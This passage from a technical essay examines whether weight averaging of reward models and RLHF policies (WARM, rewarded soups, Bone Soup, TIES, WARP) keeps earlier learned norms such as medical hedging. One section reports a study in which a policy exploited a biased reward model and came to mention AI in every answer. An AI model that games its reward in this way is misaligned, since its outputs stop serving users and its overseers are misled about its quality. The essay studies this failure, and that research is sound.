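When the second stage has only weakened the norm, the weight average recovers almost as much of it as the ensemble does. The gap between them is (1−s)²/4, so it grows with the square of the change in the weights, like the error in the linear expansion. Averaging weakens the norm most when the later model has lost it entirely or never had it.

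An experiment with image classifiers supports both parts of this inference. Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning*, trained a small network to sort photographs into 100 classes and then gave it a shortcut. In one dataset, half of the images had a small coloured square in one corner, and its colour indicated the class. In another, a patch of grey noise in the opposite corner did the same. They trained models on the two datasets either one after the other or in parallel from the same starting point, then merged the models.

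The model trained on the coloured square classified 98.6% of images correctly when the square was present and about 61% without any patch, an advantage of almost 38 percentage points. The table shows how much of that advantage remained.

| Training | Accuracy with the square: later model | Accuracy with the square: equal merge | Share of the advantage kept by the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 65.0% | 79.7% | 46% |
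| In parallel | 59.4% | 65.0% | 11% |

When both datasets contained the coloured square, the merged models scored 98.9% and 96.7%. Merging preserved what both models had learned. It weakened what only one had learned, though much less when that model or the other had been trained starting from its counterpart. Merging the later model with its predecessor also recovered much of a cue that the later model had almost completely forgotten.

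No value of λ kept both shortcuts at full strength. At λ = 0.7, the merge of the sequentially trained models scored 71.1% with the coloured square and 73.6% with the noise patch, and changing λ raised one score and lowered the other. These percentages do not apply to reward models, because accuracy is not proportional to the weight of a feature and a coloured square is much simpler to learn than a preference about medical advice. Hess and colleagues based their test on work by Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava, who merged language models to make them forget social biases and memorised text, a case where forgetting is useful because the lost content is unwanted.

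### When every model learns the same mistake

If averaging keeps what the models share, it also keeps their shared faults. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of reward models that all favour longer summaries. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested a similar case. They trained a policy based on Qwen2.5-7B to answer prompts containing "can you" in two ways. About half the time it gave a good answer that kept mentioning AI, and otherwise it gave a poor answer that did not. GPT-4.1 ranked the policy's answers by quality, and the researchers used the best and worst answer to each prompt as a preference pair.

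In 41% of the pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, while in 0.1% only the rejected one did. The labels were accurate, but they could not show whether an answer was preferred for its quality or for mentioning AI. To separate the two, the researchers wrote 1,000 new pairs of similar answers, one with the word and one without. An ordinary reward model scored the answer that mentioned AI higher in 76.9% of these pairs, and the WARM model did so in 96.8%.

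Averaging did not stop the bias toward mentioning AI from growing. After training on the WARM model, the policy mentioned AI in 100% of its answers. Two other methods for making reward models robust limited the share to 59% and 67%, but they also improved answer quality much less.

WARM seems to have had the strongest preference for the word because its scores varied less overall. On average, the ordinary reward model scored answers that mentioned AI 0.61 points higher than the others, and WARM scored them 0.64 points higher. But the standard deviation of all the scores was 1.68 for the ordinary model and only 0.97 for WARM. The bias stayed about the same size while other differences between answers shrank, so it decided more of the comparisons. The p² result predicts this for a feature that every run has learned, although Hahm and colleagues did not test that explanation.

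They also mixed biased pairs into ordinary preference data. When these pairs made up 5% of the dataset, the bias grew during best-of-N selection at a rate comparable to the original experiment. This test used a standard reward model, but it shows that a pattern can be rare in the data and still be easy to learn. The p in the derivation is the share of models that learned a feature, not the share of pairs that contain it. If hedging appears in 5% of a dataset and every run learns it, averaging those runs should preserve it. The risk of losing it comes from averaging them with models trained on other data.

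### Reward models do not share a scale

So far, each model has had an equal say in the average. In practice, one can outweigh the other because its scores are further apart. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the difference between two scores reflects how consistent the labels are. If a share q of labellers prefer one answer to another, the loss is lowest when the difference is

d = log(q / (1 − q))

The reward difference between two answers is 1.10 points when 75% of labellers agree on which is better and 2.94 points when 95% do. If they all agree, the difference keeps growing throughout training. Two reward models can therefore rank answers equally well and still use very different scales.

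This matters for retention because labellers agree more about some norms than others. They may disagree about how much an answer should hedge, but they can easily see which of two answers is shorter. Suppose the reward model for A scores a hedged answer 1.10 points above a shorter one, while the reward model for B scores the shorter one 2.94 points higher. An equal ensemble scores the shorter answer 0.92 points higher. The two answers tie only at λ = 0.27, so a developer who chose λ = 0.5 to treat the two preferences equally would have given B most of the influence.

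With an ensemble, the developer can correct this difference in scale by dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation on a common set of answers. A weight average is harder to correct. Dividing the head's weights by the same number rescales the scores, but part of the difference may come from the layers below, which the merge averages separately. WARM largely avoids the problem because its models share the same data and initial head.

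Reward models can score on very different scales. Hahm and colleagues scored the same answers with four publicly available reward models, and the standard deviations of the scores ranged from 0.04 to 9.39. Even the two models built on the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model differed almost fourfold, at 2.43 and 9.39.

Merging can also change the scale of the rewards, which affects the policy trained on them. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β, the strength of the KL penalty in RLHF. If merging compresses the scores, the policy stays closer to its reference model unless the developer lowers β. Ramé and colleagues found that WARM worked best with a smaller KL penalty than a single reward model did. They attribute this to WARM's resistance to reward hacking, but a smaller spread of scores could also contribute. Staying closer to the reference model may even help retention,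 since a policy is more likely to keep hedging if its reference model hedges.

### Merging a reward model with its predecessor

To measure retention in a merged reward model, a researcher would compare the old model, the new one and the merge on held-out pairs from the earlier dataset. Three studies of two-model merges come close to this in different ways. (Reward models averaged across successive rounds of RLHF belong to a later section.)

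Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, merged reward models explicitly to avoid forgetting. To correct an existing reward model that favoured attractive but wrong answers, they wrote about 8,500 new pairs in which the rejected answer reads well but contains a serious error. Training the existing model further on these pairs could have erased preferences it had already learned, so they trained a second reward model from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the new pairs and 71,500 of the existing model's training pairs. They then merged the two models in equal proportion with SLERP, which follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line.

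| Test | Number of pairs | Existing model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 358 | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Difficult chat | 456 | 65.1% | 80.7% |
| Safety | 740 | 87.8% | 89.0% |
| Reasoning | 1,968 | 86.4% | 90.6% |
| Bias towards long answers | 17 | 41.2% | 82.4% |
| Bias towards familiar facts | 12 | 91.7% | 58.3% |

The merged model learned much of what the new pairs taught and kept most of the old model's accuracy. Its accuracy drop on ordinary chat amounts to about eight pairs. The drop on familiar facts is much larger in percentage terms but amounts to only four pairs. The familiar-facts test checks whether a reward model prefers an answer that follows the instruction over one that repeats a well-known saying or fact. Park and colleagues suspect that their new data did not cover the bias toward familiar answers well.

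The results do not show how much the merge contributed. Park and colleagues do not report scores for the second reward model on its own, and it had already been trained on a large sample of the earlier data. Replay alone might have preserved the old judgements equally well. The tests are also general benchmarks, not held-out pairs from the first model's training data, so they could miss the loss of a narrow norm.

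In *DogeRM*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) merged a reward model with language models that had never learned from preference pairs. They wanted to improve its judgement of mathematics and code without collecting expert preferences. They averaged the shared layers, giving the specialised model 35% of the weight, and kept the reward model's own head. After a merge with MAmmoTH-7B, a model trained on mathematics, accuracy on mathematical answers rose from 68.2% to 85.2%. Accuracy barely changed on ordinary chat (95.8% to 96.1%), but fell on difficult chat (47.6% to 44.7%) and safety (44.6% to 43.8%).

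Encouragingly, a merge that gave a third of the weight to a model with no preference training did little damage to existing preferences. But on difficult chat and safety, the reward model scored below the 50% expected from guessing even before the merge, so it had few correct judgements to lose. Accuracy fell when the specialised model's share became large. Lin and colleagues recommend a share between 20% and 50%.

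When a reward model was merged with a model trained on code, the gap between its scores for good and bad answers to code problems narrowed steadily as the code model's share increased. Yet at a share of 35%, accuracy on those problems was 84.3%, up from 78.9% before the merge. A merged reward model can therefore rank answers better while separating their scores less, and a developer who checks only accuracy would miss the change in scale.

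Merging worked less well for a reward model for generated images. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) merged the reward model with the vision-language model it was trained from, to try to preserve the earlier model's visual reasoning. The merge recovered none of that ability at any λ, and the unmerged reward model remained the best at predicting preferences. The two models did not show linear mode connectivity for visual reasoning, even though one was trained from the other. The experiment measured the loss of an ability rather than of an earlier norm, but it shows that a shared starting point does not guarantee a useful merge.

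## Can a merged policy serve earlier and later preferences that conflict?

A merged policy can serve two conflicting preferences when some answers satisfy both reasonably well. Averaging cannot satisfy both when one preference is to refuse a prompt and the other is to answer it. The merged policy then follows whichever preference changed its outputs more, or switches between them at random. Most experiments on merging policies use preferences that conflict only mildly, with the policies trained in parallel rather than one after the other.

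### How rewarded soups works

The method in *Rewarded soups* starts from one language model that has undergone pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. It has three steps:

1. Train one policy for each reward, always starting from that same model.
2. Average the policies' weights with many different sets of coefficients that add up to one, and score each merged policy on validation examples.
3. Keep the merged policy that scores best on what the user wants, and run it as an ordinary single model.

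Merging lets developers wait until after training to decide how much each reward matters. The usual alternative, multi-objective reinforcement learning, combines the rewards before training and needs a new training run for each weighting.

The method rests on two working hypotheses. One extends linear mode connectivity to several rewards. If R_k(θ) is the average score of policy θ on reward k, then for every reward and every set of coefficients,

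R_k(Σ λ_i θ_i) ≥ Σ λ_i R_k(θ_i)

If policy A scores 10 on harmlessness and policy B scores 4, merging them with equal weight should give a policy that scores at least 7. Its helpfulness score should likewise be at least the average of theirs. The other, stronger hypothesis is that the merged policies cover the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot improve on one reward without losing on another. A merge that scores 7 on both rewards could meet the first two conditions and still fall short of the front, if joint training reached 9 on both.

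It follows that if the merged policies cover the Pareto front, then for any user whose own reward is a linear mix, (1−μ)R_1 + μR_2, some λ gives an optimal policy. The best policy for the mix must lie on the front, because a policy that did better on both rewards would also have a higher weighted sum. This lemma does not guarantee that λ equals μ, although setting them equal came close to the optimum in an image-captioning experiment. It also does not cover users who care about something that neither reward measures.

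### What the LLaMA experiments found

The main language experiments used LLaMA-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model. For summaries of Reuters news and Reddit posts, one reward model gave higher scores for completeness and the other for factual accuracy. The merged policies scored above the straight line between the two original policies' scores, as the first hypothesis requires. Their front also passed through the point reached by a policy trained on the average of the two rewards.

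The researchers compared whole fronts by measuring the area between each front and an ideal point, which they call the hypervolume. Lower is better on this version of the measure. On Reuters news, soups scored 0.367, about 8% worse than multi-objective training at 0.340. On Reddit posts, soups did slightly better, scoring 1.176 against 1.186. The soups required two training runs, compared with many for multi-objective training.

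The rewards in these experiments did not conflict much. A short summary can be both complete and accurate, and in the question-answering, film-review and assistant tasks, all the reward models scored answers on whether they were adequate. The experiments measured trade-offs between rewards learned in parallel, so they provide little evidence about whether a merged policy retains an earlier norm.

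### Using the earlier norm as an ingredient

To apply the method to the hedging example, a developer would train policy A on the medical pairs and policy B on the brevity pairs, starting both from the supervised model, and then merge them. *Rewarded soups* suggests this use in its appendix, arguing that developers could keep adding new opinions without losing old behaviour, but does not test it.

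Both policies need the same starting point to stay close enough for averaging to work, but this may not be sufficient. *LEMUR* (2026) reports a test of two control policies for a simulated running robot. They had the same initial weights and learned from teachers with similar priorities (60/40 and 40/60 across two objectives), but no interpolation between them gave an adequate compromise. Averaging probably failed because it relies on fine-tuning from a well-trained model.

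Training the second policy from the first changes what λ does. Let θ_0 be the supervised model, τ_A the task vector from training on A, τ_B the one from training on B separately, and τ_B|A the one from training on B after A. The two merges are

parallel: θ_0 + (1−λ)τ_A + λτ_B

sequential: θ_0 + τ_A + λτ_B|A

At λ = 0.5, the parallel merge halves both updates, while the sequential merge keeps the whole update from A and halves only the later one. This fits the result of Hess and colleagues, whose sequential merge kept much more of the earlier cue than their parallel merge did. But if τ_B|A includes a reversal of the earlier norm, the sequential merge applies part of that reversal. The parallel merge requires the developer to have saved the model from before A and to train on B from that checkpoint.

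One captioning experiment in *Rewarded soups* comes close to the sequential case. The starting model had already been trained to maximise CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption matches ones written by people. The researchers trained four more models from it on other caption scores, then averaged the weights of all five, including the starting model. The average beat the starting model on every score except CIDEr, the earlier objective. CIDEr is a caption statistic, however, and not a human preference.

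### When the two norms demand opposite answers

Suppose the old policy learned to refuse a request and the new one learned to answer it. The log-odds of refusing, log(P(refuse) / P(answer)), are zero when the two outcomes are equally likely and positive when refusal is more likely. If the two policies are close, the merged policy's log-odds should be roughly the weighted average of theirs.

| Old policy | New policy | Equal merge |
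|---|---|---|
| +2 (refuses 88% of the time) | −2 (refuses 12%) | 0 (refuses 50%) |
| +3 (refuses 95%) | −1 (refuses 27%) | +1 (refuses 73%) |

In the first case, the merged policy refuses half the time and follows neither norm, so two users who ask the same question can get opposite treatment. In the second, it favors the old norm because training on that norm moved the log-odds further. The larger shift may reflect a longer training run or more consistent labels rather than a more important norm. If the log-odds are a for the old policy and −b for the new one, the merged policy is evenly split at λ = a/(a+b), which is 0.75 in the second case.

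Retraining on an equal mix of the two rewards would not remove the coin-flip, which comes from weighting opposite instructions equally. Under the RLHF objective, the best policy's log-odds between two responses equal the reference policy's log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by β. If both policies had the same reference and β, averaging their log-odds gives exactly the best policy for the average reward.

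The order of training also matters. Assume that the supervised model is neutral, with log-odds of 0, and that the reward from B shifts the log-odds by −2. If training on B starts from policy A and uses it as the reference, the later policy ends at +2 − 2 = 0. Its equal merge with A ends at +1, which favors the old norm only because that norm was trained first.

Averaging works better when a compromise between the two preferences exists. Suppose the old policy refuses 85% of the time, gives a cautious answer 14% of the time and gives a plain answer 1% of the time, while the new policy refuses 1% of the time, gives a cautious answer 14% of the time and gives a plain answer 85% of the time. Averaging their log-probabilities and normalising the result makes the cautious answer the most likely, at 43%, with 28% for each of the others. The average favours answers to which neither policy assigns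 a very low probability.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, give an example of such a compromise from a single policy whose prompt specifies the desired trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. They asked it which animals a person could hunt for fun. It listed animals when all the weight was on helpfulness and refused when all the weight was on harmlessness. With equal weights, it listed animals and advised the user to check local laws and get a licence.

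Merging can fail even when the prompt states which behaviour the user wants. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, fine-tuned one model to answer briefly and another to reason at length, then merged them. The merged model tended to answer in the style of the model with the larger coefficient, whatever the prompt asked for. Each original model was trained on only one style, so neither had been trained to switch on request.

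When Kim and colleagues trained each model on a mix of 70% its own style and 30% the other, the merged model kept the two styles separate. They used supervised fine-tuning and measured the length and accuracy of answers, so the result may not carry over to preference training. For a developer with datasets A and B, doing the same would mean adding examples from A to the training on B. This is replay, and it requires the earlier data that merging was supposed to make unnecessary.

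### How far soups fall short of the Pareto front

Rewarded soups can miss the Pareto front because the best compromise may lie off the line between the policies, as in the earlier curvature example. The appendix to *Rewarded soups* bounds the loss for quadratic rewards whose weights do not interact. For a user who values both rewards equally, and two policies that each lose Δ on the other's reward, the bound simplifies to

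shortfall ≤ (Δ/4) × ((M−1)/(M+1))²

M is the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures for any one weight. When the curvatures are equal, M is 1 and the best merge is optimal. The shortfall is at most 3% of Δ when M is 2, at most 17% when M is 10, and never more than 25%.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, illustrate the problem with a model that has two weights, x and y:

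r_1 = −(x−1)² − (y−1)²

r_2 = −(x−3)² − 4(y+1)²

The best weights are (1, 1) for the first reward and (3, −1) for the second. For a user who values both rewards equally, the best weights are (2, −0.6), with an average reward of −2.6. Averaging the two sets of weights gives (2, 0), which has a lower average reward of −3.5.

Much of this gap comes from the choice of λ. The average reward along the line between the two models is −4λ² − 10(1−λ)², which peaks at about −2.86 when λ is 0.71. Choosing λ on validation data, as *Rewarded soups* recommends, would remove about 70% of the gap. The rest remains because the optimum lies off the line.

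The proposed repair, Bone Soup, trains each ingredient on a mixture of rewards. In the example, one model learns from 40% of r_1 and 60% of r_2, and the other from the reverse. Their equal merge is about (2, −0.58), which is almost optimal. The ingredients start closer to the compromise, so averaging has less distance to cover. If β_mix is the share of the main reward in each ingredient's mixture, a user who gives weight μ to the first reward needs a coefficient of

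(β_mix + μ − 1) / (2β_mix − 1)

for the first ingredient, as *Merge and Guide* (2025) derives. At β_mix = 0.7, equal weights give a coefficient of 0.5. A user who cares only about the first reward needs 1.75, with −0.75 for the other ingredient. This goes beyond the trained models, where connectivity between them offers no assurance.

Xie and colleagues found better fronts for Bone Soup than for rewarded soups in all six of their two-reward comparisons. Their method also amplifies the merged update, with a strength chosen on validation data. Lee and colleagues left that step out because the released code tuned the strength on data that overlapped with the training set. Bone Soup still had a higher hypervolume than rewarded soups on LLaMA-2-7B (higher is better in Lee and colleagues' version of the measure). Lee and colleagues' own method, the single policy that reads the trade-off in its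 prompt, scored higher still.

| Method | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Good and faithful summaries | GPU hours (first task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soup | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 | at least 18.8 |
| Single policy with the trade-off in its prompt | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 | 9.0 |

Training a separate policy for each of eleven trade-offs took 102 GPU hours. Merging takes much less GPU time, but another method took even less when both rewards were available from the start.

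Bone Soup and the prompt-controlled policy need both rewards in the same training run, so a developer who has deleted dataset A can use these methods only if they saved a reward model trained on A. A policy trained on A before B existed cannot be a Bone Soup ingredient, because its training reward did not include B.

*Pareto Merging* (Chen and Kwok, 2024) adds a small component to a merged model and adjusts that component's weights to the user's preferences, so one stored model can produce many trade-offs. For two image classifiers, this method took 114 million parameters and produced better trade-offs than a rewarded soup, which took 227 million because it stores both models.

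Most of the improvement seems to depend on having data. When Chen and Kwok merged eight classifiers with equal priorities and no data, the new component raised average accuracy from 69.1% to 69.2%. When they added it to a method that uses unlabelled images, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 84.9%. That method adjusts the merge to make the model's predictions more confident. This helps with image labels but would not settle a conflict between norms, because a policy that refuses half the time could become more confident by always refusing or by never refusing.

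### Reducing interference between updates

Several methods edit the task vectors before combining them. *TIES-Merging* (2023) targets small, noisy changes and disagreements about direction. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) sets out its steps:

1. Set the smallest changes in each task vector to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
3. Average only the changes with that sign, multiply the result by a chosen factor and add it to the starting model.

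If A raises a weight by 0.3 and B lowers it by 0.1, plain averaging raises it by 0.1. TIES discards B's change and raises the weight by 0.3, before the final scaling. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) counts this as an advantage for conflicting values, because it preserves the dominant signal in each parameter. But TIES could also discard a norm that training taught through small changes. *MAPES* (2026) criticizes such methods for relying mainly on the size of a change and not identifying which directions improve alignment with preferences.

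DARE randomly sets a share of each task vector's entries to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it drops 90% of the changes, two task vectors overlap at only 1% of the weights. But the enlarged changes equal the original update on average, so to a first approximation, averaging conflicting preferences with log-odds of +2 and −2 would still give about 0.

In Chen and Kwok's comparison of methods for merging eight image classifiers, plain averaging reached 65.8% accuracy, DARE 68.9% and TIES 72.4%, while the separate classifiers averaged 90.5%. These figures come from unrelated tasks, where interference is accidental and the goals do not conflict.

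*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops geometric alignment merging for LoRA updates learned from preference pairs. The method splits each update into input directions, output directions and a matrix of strengths that connects them. Two updates can use the same directions but list them differently, so the method rotates each set of directions to match a reference update. It then averages the three parts separately and multiplies the averages together.

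Qwen3-8B was trained with DPO on three sets of answers to mathematics problems. Each set came from a different family of models, and the larger model's answers were marked as preferred over the smaller one's. The table shows average scores on four reasoning benchmarks.

| Method | Preference datasets | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 72.5 |
| Best single dataset | 1 | 77.2 |
| Sequential DPO | 2 | 71.0 |
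| Joint DPO | 3 | 74.9 |
| Plain averaging | 3 | 76.5 |
| TIES | 3 | 77.7 |
| Geometric alignment merging | 3 | 79.3 |

All three datasets rewarded better mathematical answers, so their preferences largely agreed. A test with search agents showed a greater contrast. After one update, the model adapted its searches in 88.9% of cases but verified information in only 5.3%. After another, it adapted its searches in 14.7% and verified information in 75.9%. The merged model scored 56.7% and 61.2%, above the average of the two originals on both behaviours. An agent can do both, so a good compromise exists in this case.

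The method's equations show that it would not resolve a direct conflict. If two updates use the same directions, the rotations align them perfectly and the result equals the plain average, so two exactly opposite updates still cancel. Alignment can reduce accidental interference, but it does not determine which of two opposed norms the model should follow.

### Who chooses λ?

Choosing λ means deciding how much weight to give the people who labelled A relative to those who labelled B. Tuning λ on validation data does not avoid this decision. If the validation set contains 900 pairs from B and 100 from A, the λ with the highest accuracy will probably favour B. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) describes trying random coefficients and keeping those with the lowest loss, but someone must first decide how to weight the objectives in that loss. *Multi-Objective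 Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026) instead searches for a range of good trade-offs and leaves people to choose between them.

*Rewarded soups* argues that choosing the trade-off after training is fairer, because engineers no longer have to guess it in advance and the people affected can take part. If their preferences change, they can adjust λ without retraining. But the paper also warns that personalised models may reinforce users' biases, and it supports limits on what users can change. For medical hedging, a limit might be a minimum rate of warnings that users cannot override.

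The public can learn little from the value of λ alone, since the same λ can favour either norm depending on how strongly each policy learned its own. Developers could instead publish how often the merged policy hedges or refuses at each setting they considered.

The choice is hardest when people have come to reject the earlier norm. Suppose dataset A also taught the model to refuse questions about contraception, and dataset B rewards answering them because people now consider those refusals harmful. Merging in the old policy would restore some of the refusals that the new labels were meant to correct, and the users who are refused would be worse off.

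Dropping an old norm could also be a mistake. The people who labelled B may be a different group from those who labelled A, in which case nobody has changed their mind. The new sample may be small, or may leave out people whom the old norm protected. These are good reasons to keep the old checkpoint and check who rejected the norm and why, but weaker reasons to keep applying the norm to users in the meantime. The case for keeping a norm is much stronger when it is absent from B, as with hedging, because its absence is not evidence that anyone rejected it.

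A single λ cannot adjust these two norms separately. Suppose that during training on B, the log-odds of hedging fall from +2 to −1 and the log-odds of refusing contraception questions fall from +2 to −2. At λ = 0.6, the merged policy hedges 55% of the time and still refuses 40% of the time. A lower λ increases both hedging and refusals.

The developer would do better to divide dataset A by norm, train a separate policy on each part, and merge all but the one that learned the rejected norm. This requires the original preference pairs, or separate policies saved before anyone knew which norms would last.

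## How does averaging a policy with its own earlier weights protect what it knew?

Averaging a policy with an earlier checkpoint reverses part of the training between them, so the merged policy recovers some of what that training damaged but loses some of what it added. In most published experiments, the earlier checkpoint comes from before preference training. Merging with it recovered abilities such as translation, but it can't restore preferences learned from pairs of responses, because the checkpoint never had them. When researchers also measured behaviour learned in the later training, such as avoiding toxic text, merging usually weakened it.

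### The three stages of WARP

The most elaborate method of this kind is WARP (weight averaged rewarded policies; Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024), a companion to WARM. It combines three kinds of weight averaging in one RLHF procedure, designed to raise the reward while keeping the policy close to its starting model. A policy that moves far from that model can lose abilities from pretraining and exploit errors in the reward model.

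The first stage changes the KL penalty. Instead of a fixed reference policy, WARP uses a moving one, called the anchor. It is an exponential moving average of the policy's own weights, which changes a little after every training step:

θ_ema ← (1 − μ)θ_ema + μθ_policy

With μ = 0.01, the anchor trails the policy by roughly 100 steps. The penalty holds the policy near its starting point at first, then lets it move farther away as the anchor follows. With a fixed anchor, the reward stopped rising at about −0.62 (on an arbitrary scale) when the penalty strength β was 0.1, and at about −0.46 when β was 0.01. Without any penalty, the KL divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 steps, and the researchers ended the run. The moving anchor let the reward rise further than in either run with a fixed anchor, without the runaway KL divergence.

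This stage does little by itself to protect an earlier norm. The starting weights make up less than 1% of the moving average after 500 steps, and the first round lasts 9,000 steps. For most of the round, the penalty limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it ends up from its starting point.

In the second stage, WARP merges several policies trained in parallel from the same starting weights θ_init. Each run has its own moving anchor and sees the prompts in a different order. For two policies with task vectors δ_1 and δ_2 at an angle Ω to each other, the merge is

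θ_slerp = θ_init + [sin((1−λ)Ω) / sin Ω] δ_1 + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] δ_2

WARP applies spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) to each layer separately. The SLERP coefficient λ divides the weight between two policies trained in parallel, so neither is the earlier model.

The third stage averages the result with the starting weights:

θ_η = (1 − η)θ_init + ηθ_slerp

Here η is a merging coefficient in the usual sense. This is the only stage that directly restores what the policy has lost. The procedure can then repeat, starting from θ_η.

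### Why the spherical merge keeps the update large

If one person walks a kilometre north and another walks a kilometre east, the point midway between them is only 0.71 km from where they started. Linear averaging shrinks updates in the same way. For two task vectors of equal length l, the average has length

l√(1 − 2(1 − cos Ω)(λ − λ²))

Linearly averaging two perpendicular updates of length l with λ = 0.5 gives a merged update of length 0.71l. With five perpendicular updates, the length falls to 0.45l. SLERP follows an arc around the starting point, so the merged update keeps length l. For two perpendicular updates of equal weight, it multiplies each by 0.71 instead of 0.5.

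Ramé and colleagues found that in the 28 layers of Google's open language model Gemma 7B, the task vectors of separate reinforcement learning runs were nearly perpendicular and almost equal in length. Earlier work on supervised fine-tuning had found angles of 40 to 80 degrees. Ramé's team suspects that reinforcement learning produces wider angles because each policy learns from its own answers, whereas supervised runs all imitate the same ones.

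The full sets of weights, by contrast, were almost parallel because fine-tuning changes only a small part of each, so applying SLERP to them gives nearly the same result as linear averaging. SLERP's advantage depends on applying it to the weight changes from the shared starting point.

For an equal merge of two perpendicular updates, SLERP and linear averaging move the weights in the same direction, but SLERP moves them farther. Setting η to 0.71 after SLERP would give the plain average. This fits the experiments, in which the two methods performed similarly at low KL divergence and SLERP did better at high rewards. Extending the linear average beyond η = 1 closed only part of the gap.

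The longer step also affects how strongly the merged policy keeps each change. To a first approximation, a change that only one policy made keeps 0.71 of its strength under SLERP and half under linear averaging. A change that both made keeps its full strength under linear averaging and grows to 1.41 times that under SLERP. This amplification may help explain why the merged policy earned a higher reward than either original, but it would also strengthen any fault that both had learned.

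In the experiments, SLERP mainly raised the new reward and slightly increased the KL divergence from the starting model, while linear averaging mostly reduced the divergence. A developer who mainly wants to keep earlier behaviour could reasonably prefer linear averaging.

### What the Gemma experiments found

Ramé and colleagues trained Gemma 7B on conversation prompts against one large reward model. They ran five rounds of WARP with two policies per round and started each new round from the point at η = 0.3. The first round lasted 9,000 steps, the next two 7,000 each and the last two 5,000 each.

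Interpolating back towards the starting weights gave better combinations of reward and KL divergence than stopping the training early. The researchers explain this with two inequalities:

KL(π_η ‖ π_init) ≤ η KL(π_slerp ‖ π_init)

r(π_η) ≥ (1 − η)r(π_init) + ηr(π_slerp)

If both inequalities hold, moving the weights halfway back to their earlier values removes at least half of the KL divergence and loses at most half of the gain in reward. The first inequality is derived by assuming that outputs change linearly with the weights. The second is an assumption based on the paper's measurements.

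The measured KL divergence was almost proportional to η, so going back to η = 0.3 would leave about 30% of it. Under the quadratic approximation for small updates, only 9% would remain, but the updates in these experiments were probably too large for that approximation.

The gain in reward was much smaller when the researchers skipped the second stage, which merges separate runs, and only interpolated a single policy back towards its start. Averaging four checkpoints from that one run did not help. Results kept improving as they merged more policies, up to five, the most they tried, but each policy requires another full training run.

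They then compared the policies' answers with those of three models from Mistral. A score of 1.5 means the policy's answer was always "much better", and 0 means neither model had an advantage.

| Policy | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1 (Google's release) | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One policy with a moving anchor, no merging | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
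| WARP, round 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 4 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, and the scores levelled off after the third. The first round trained two policies instead of one, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

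The round-three policy also outperformed Google's release on standard tests of ability.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemma 7B 1.1 | WARP, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Programming | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| Big-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning | 53.1 | 58.8 |

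These scores show that the final model is capable, but not that merging preserved its abilities, which would require scores for the fine-tuned model before WARP and for a policy trained without merging. Google's release was also trained differently from the WARP policy.

### What a low KL divergence can hide

Ramé and colleagues measure forgetting by a policy's KL divergence from the fine-tuned starting model. This measure does track one known loss, since a policy's answers to the same prompt became more alike as the divergence grew. But the KL divergence averages over all prompts and all differences in wording, so it can easily miss the loss of a narrow norm.

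Suppose 1% of prompts are medical and the share of hedged answers to them falls from 88% to 12%. This change requires a KL divergence of only about 1.5 on each medical prompt, which adds 0.015 to the average over all prompts. The WARP experiments compare policies with average divergences somewhat below and above 65. A policy could regain the hedging or lose it completely, and that average would barely change.

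In the experiments, policies from the third round wrote longer answers than policies from the first round at the same KL divergence from the fine-tuned model. Reward models often favour long answers, and repeated training strengthened this bias. To correct it, the researchers trained one policy with 0.0005 times the answer's length subtracted from the reward, then merged it with a policy trained without the penalty. The merge shortened the answers and gave a better combination of reward and KL divergence.

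All five rounds used the same reward model, so they did not test whether new preferences displace old ones. A developer using WARP to retain old preferences would have to choose carefully which earlier weights to interpolate towards. Ramé and colleagues found similar results whether they interpolated towards the start of the current round or all the way back to the supervised model. But if the model learned a norm in an earlier round, the first choice can preserve that norm while the second can weaken it.

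Suppose a supervised model hedges 27% of the time. Training it on A raises the rate to 88%, and then training on B lowers it to 62%. If the log-odds average linearly, merging the final policy equally with the policy trained only on A raises the rate to 78%. Merging it equally with the supervised model instead lowers the rate to 44%, because the supervised model dates from before the norm was taught.

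### The alignment tax and layer-wise averaging

WARP's third stage can also be used alone, as a single merge of the models before and after preference training. *ORBIT* (2026), which uses merging to preserve language abilities in a model fine-tuned for retrieval, traces this simple way to reduce forgetting to 2022 work by Wortsman and colleagues. The first systematic test of it after RLHF came in 2023.

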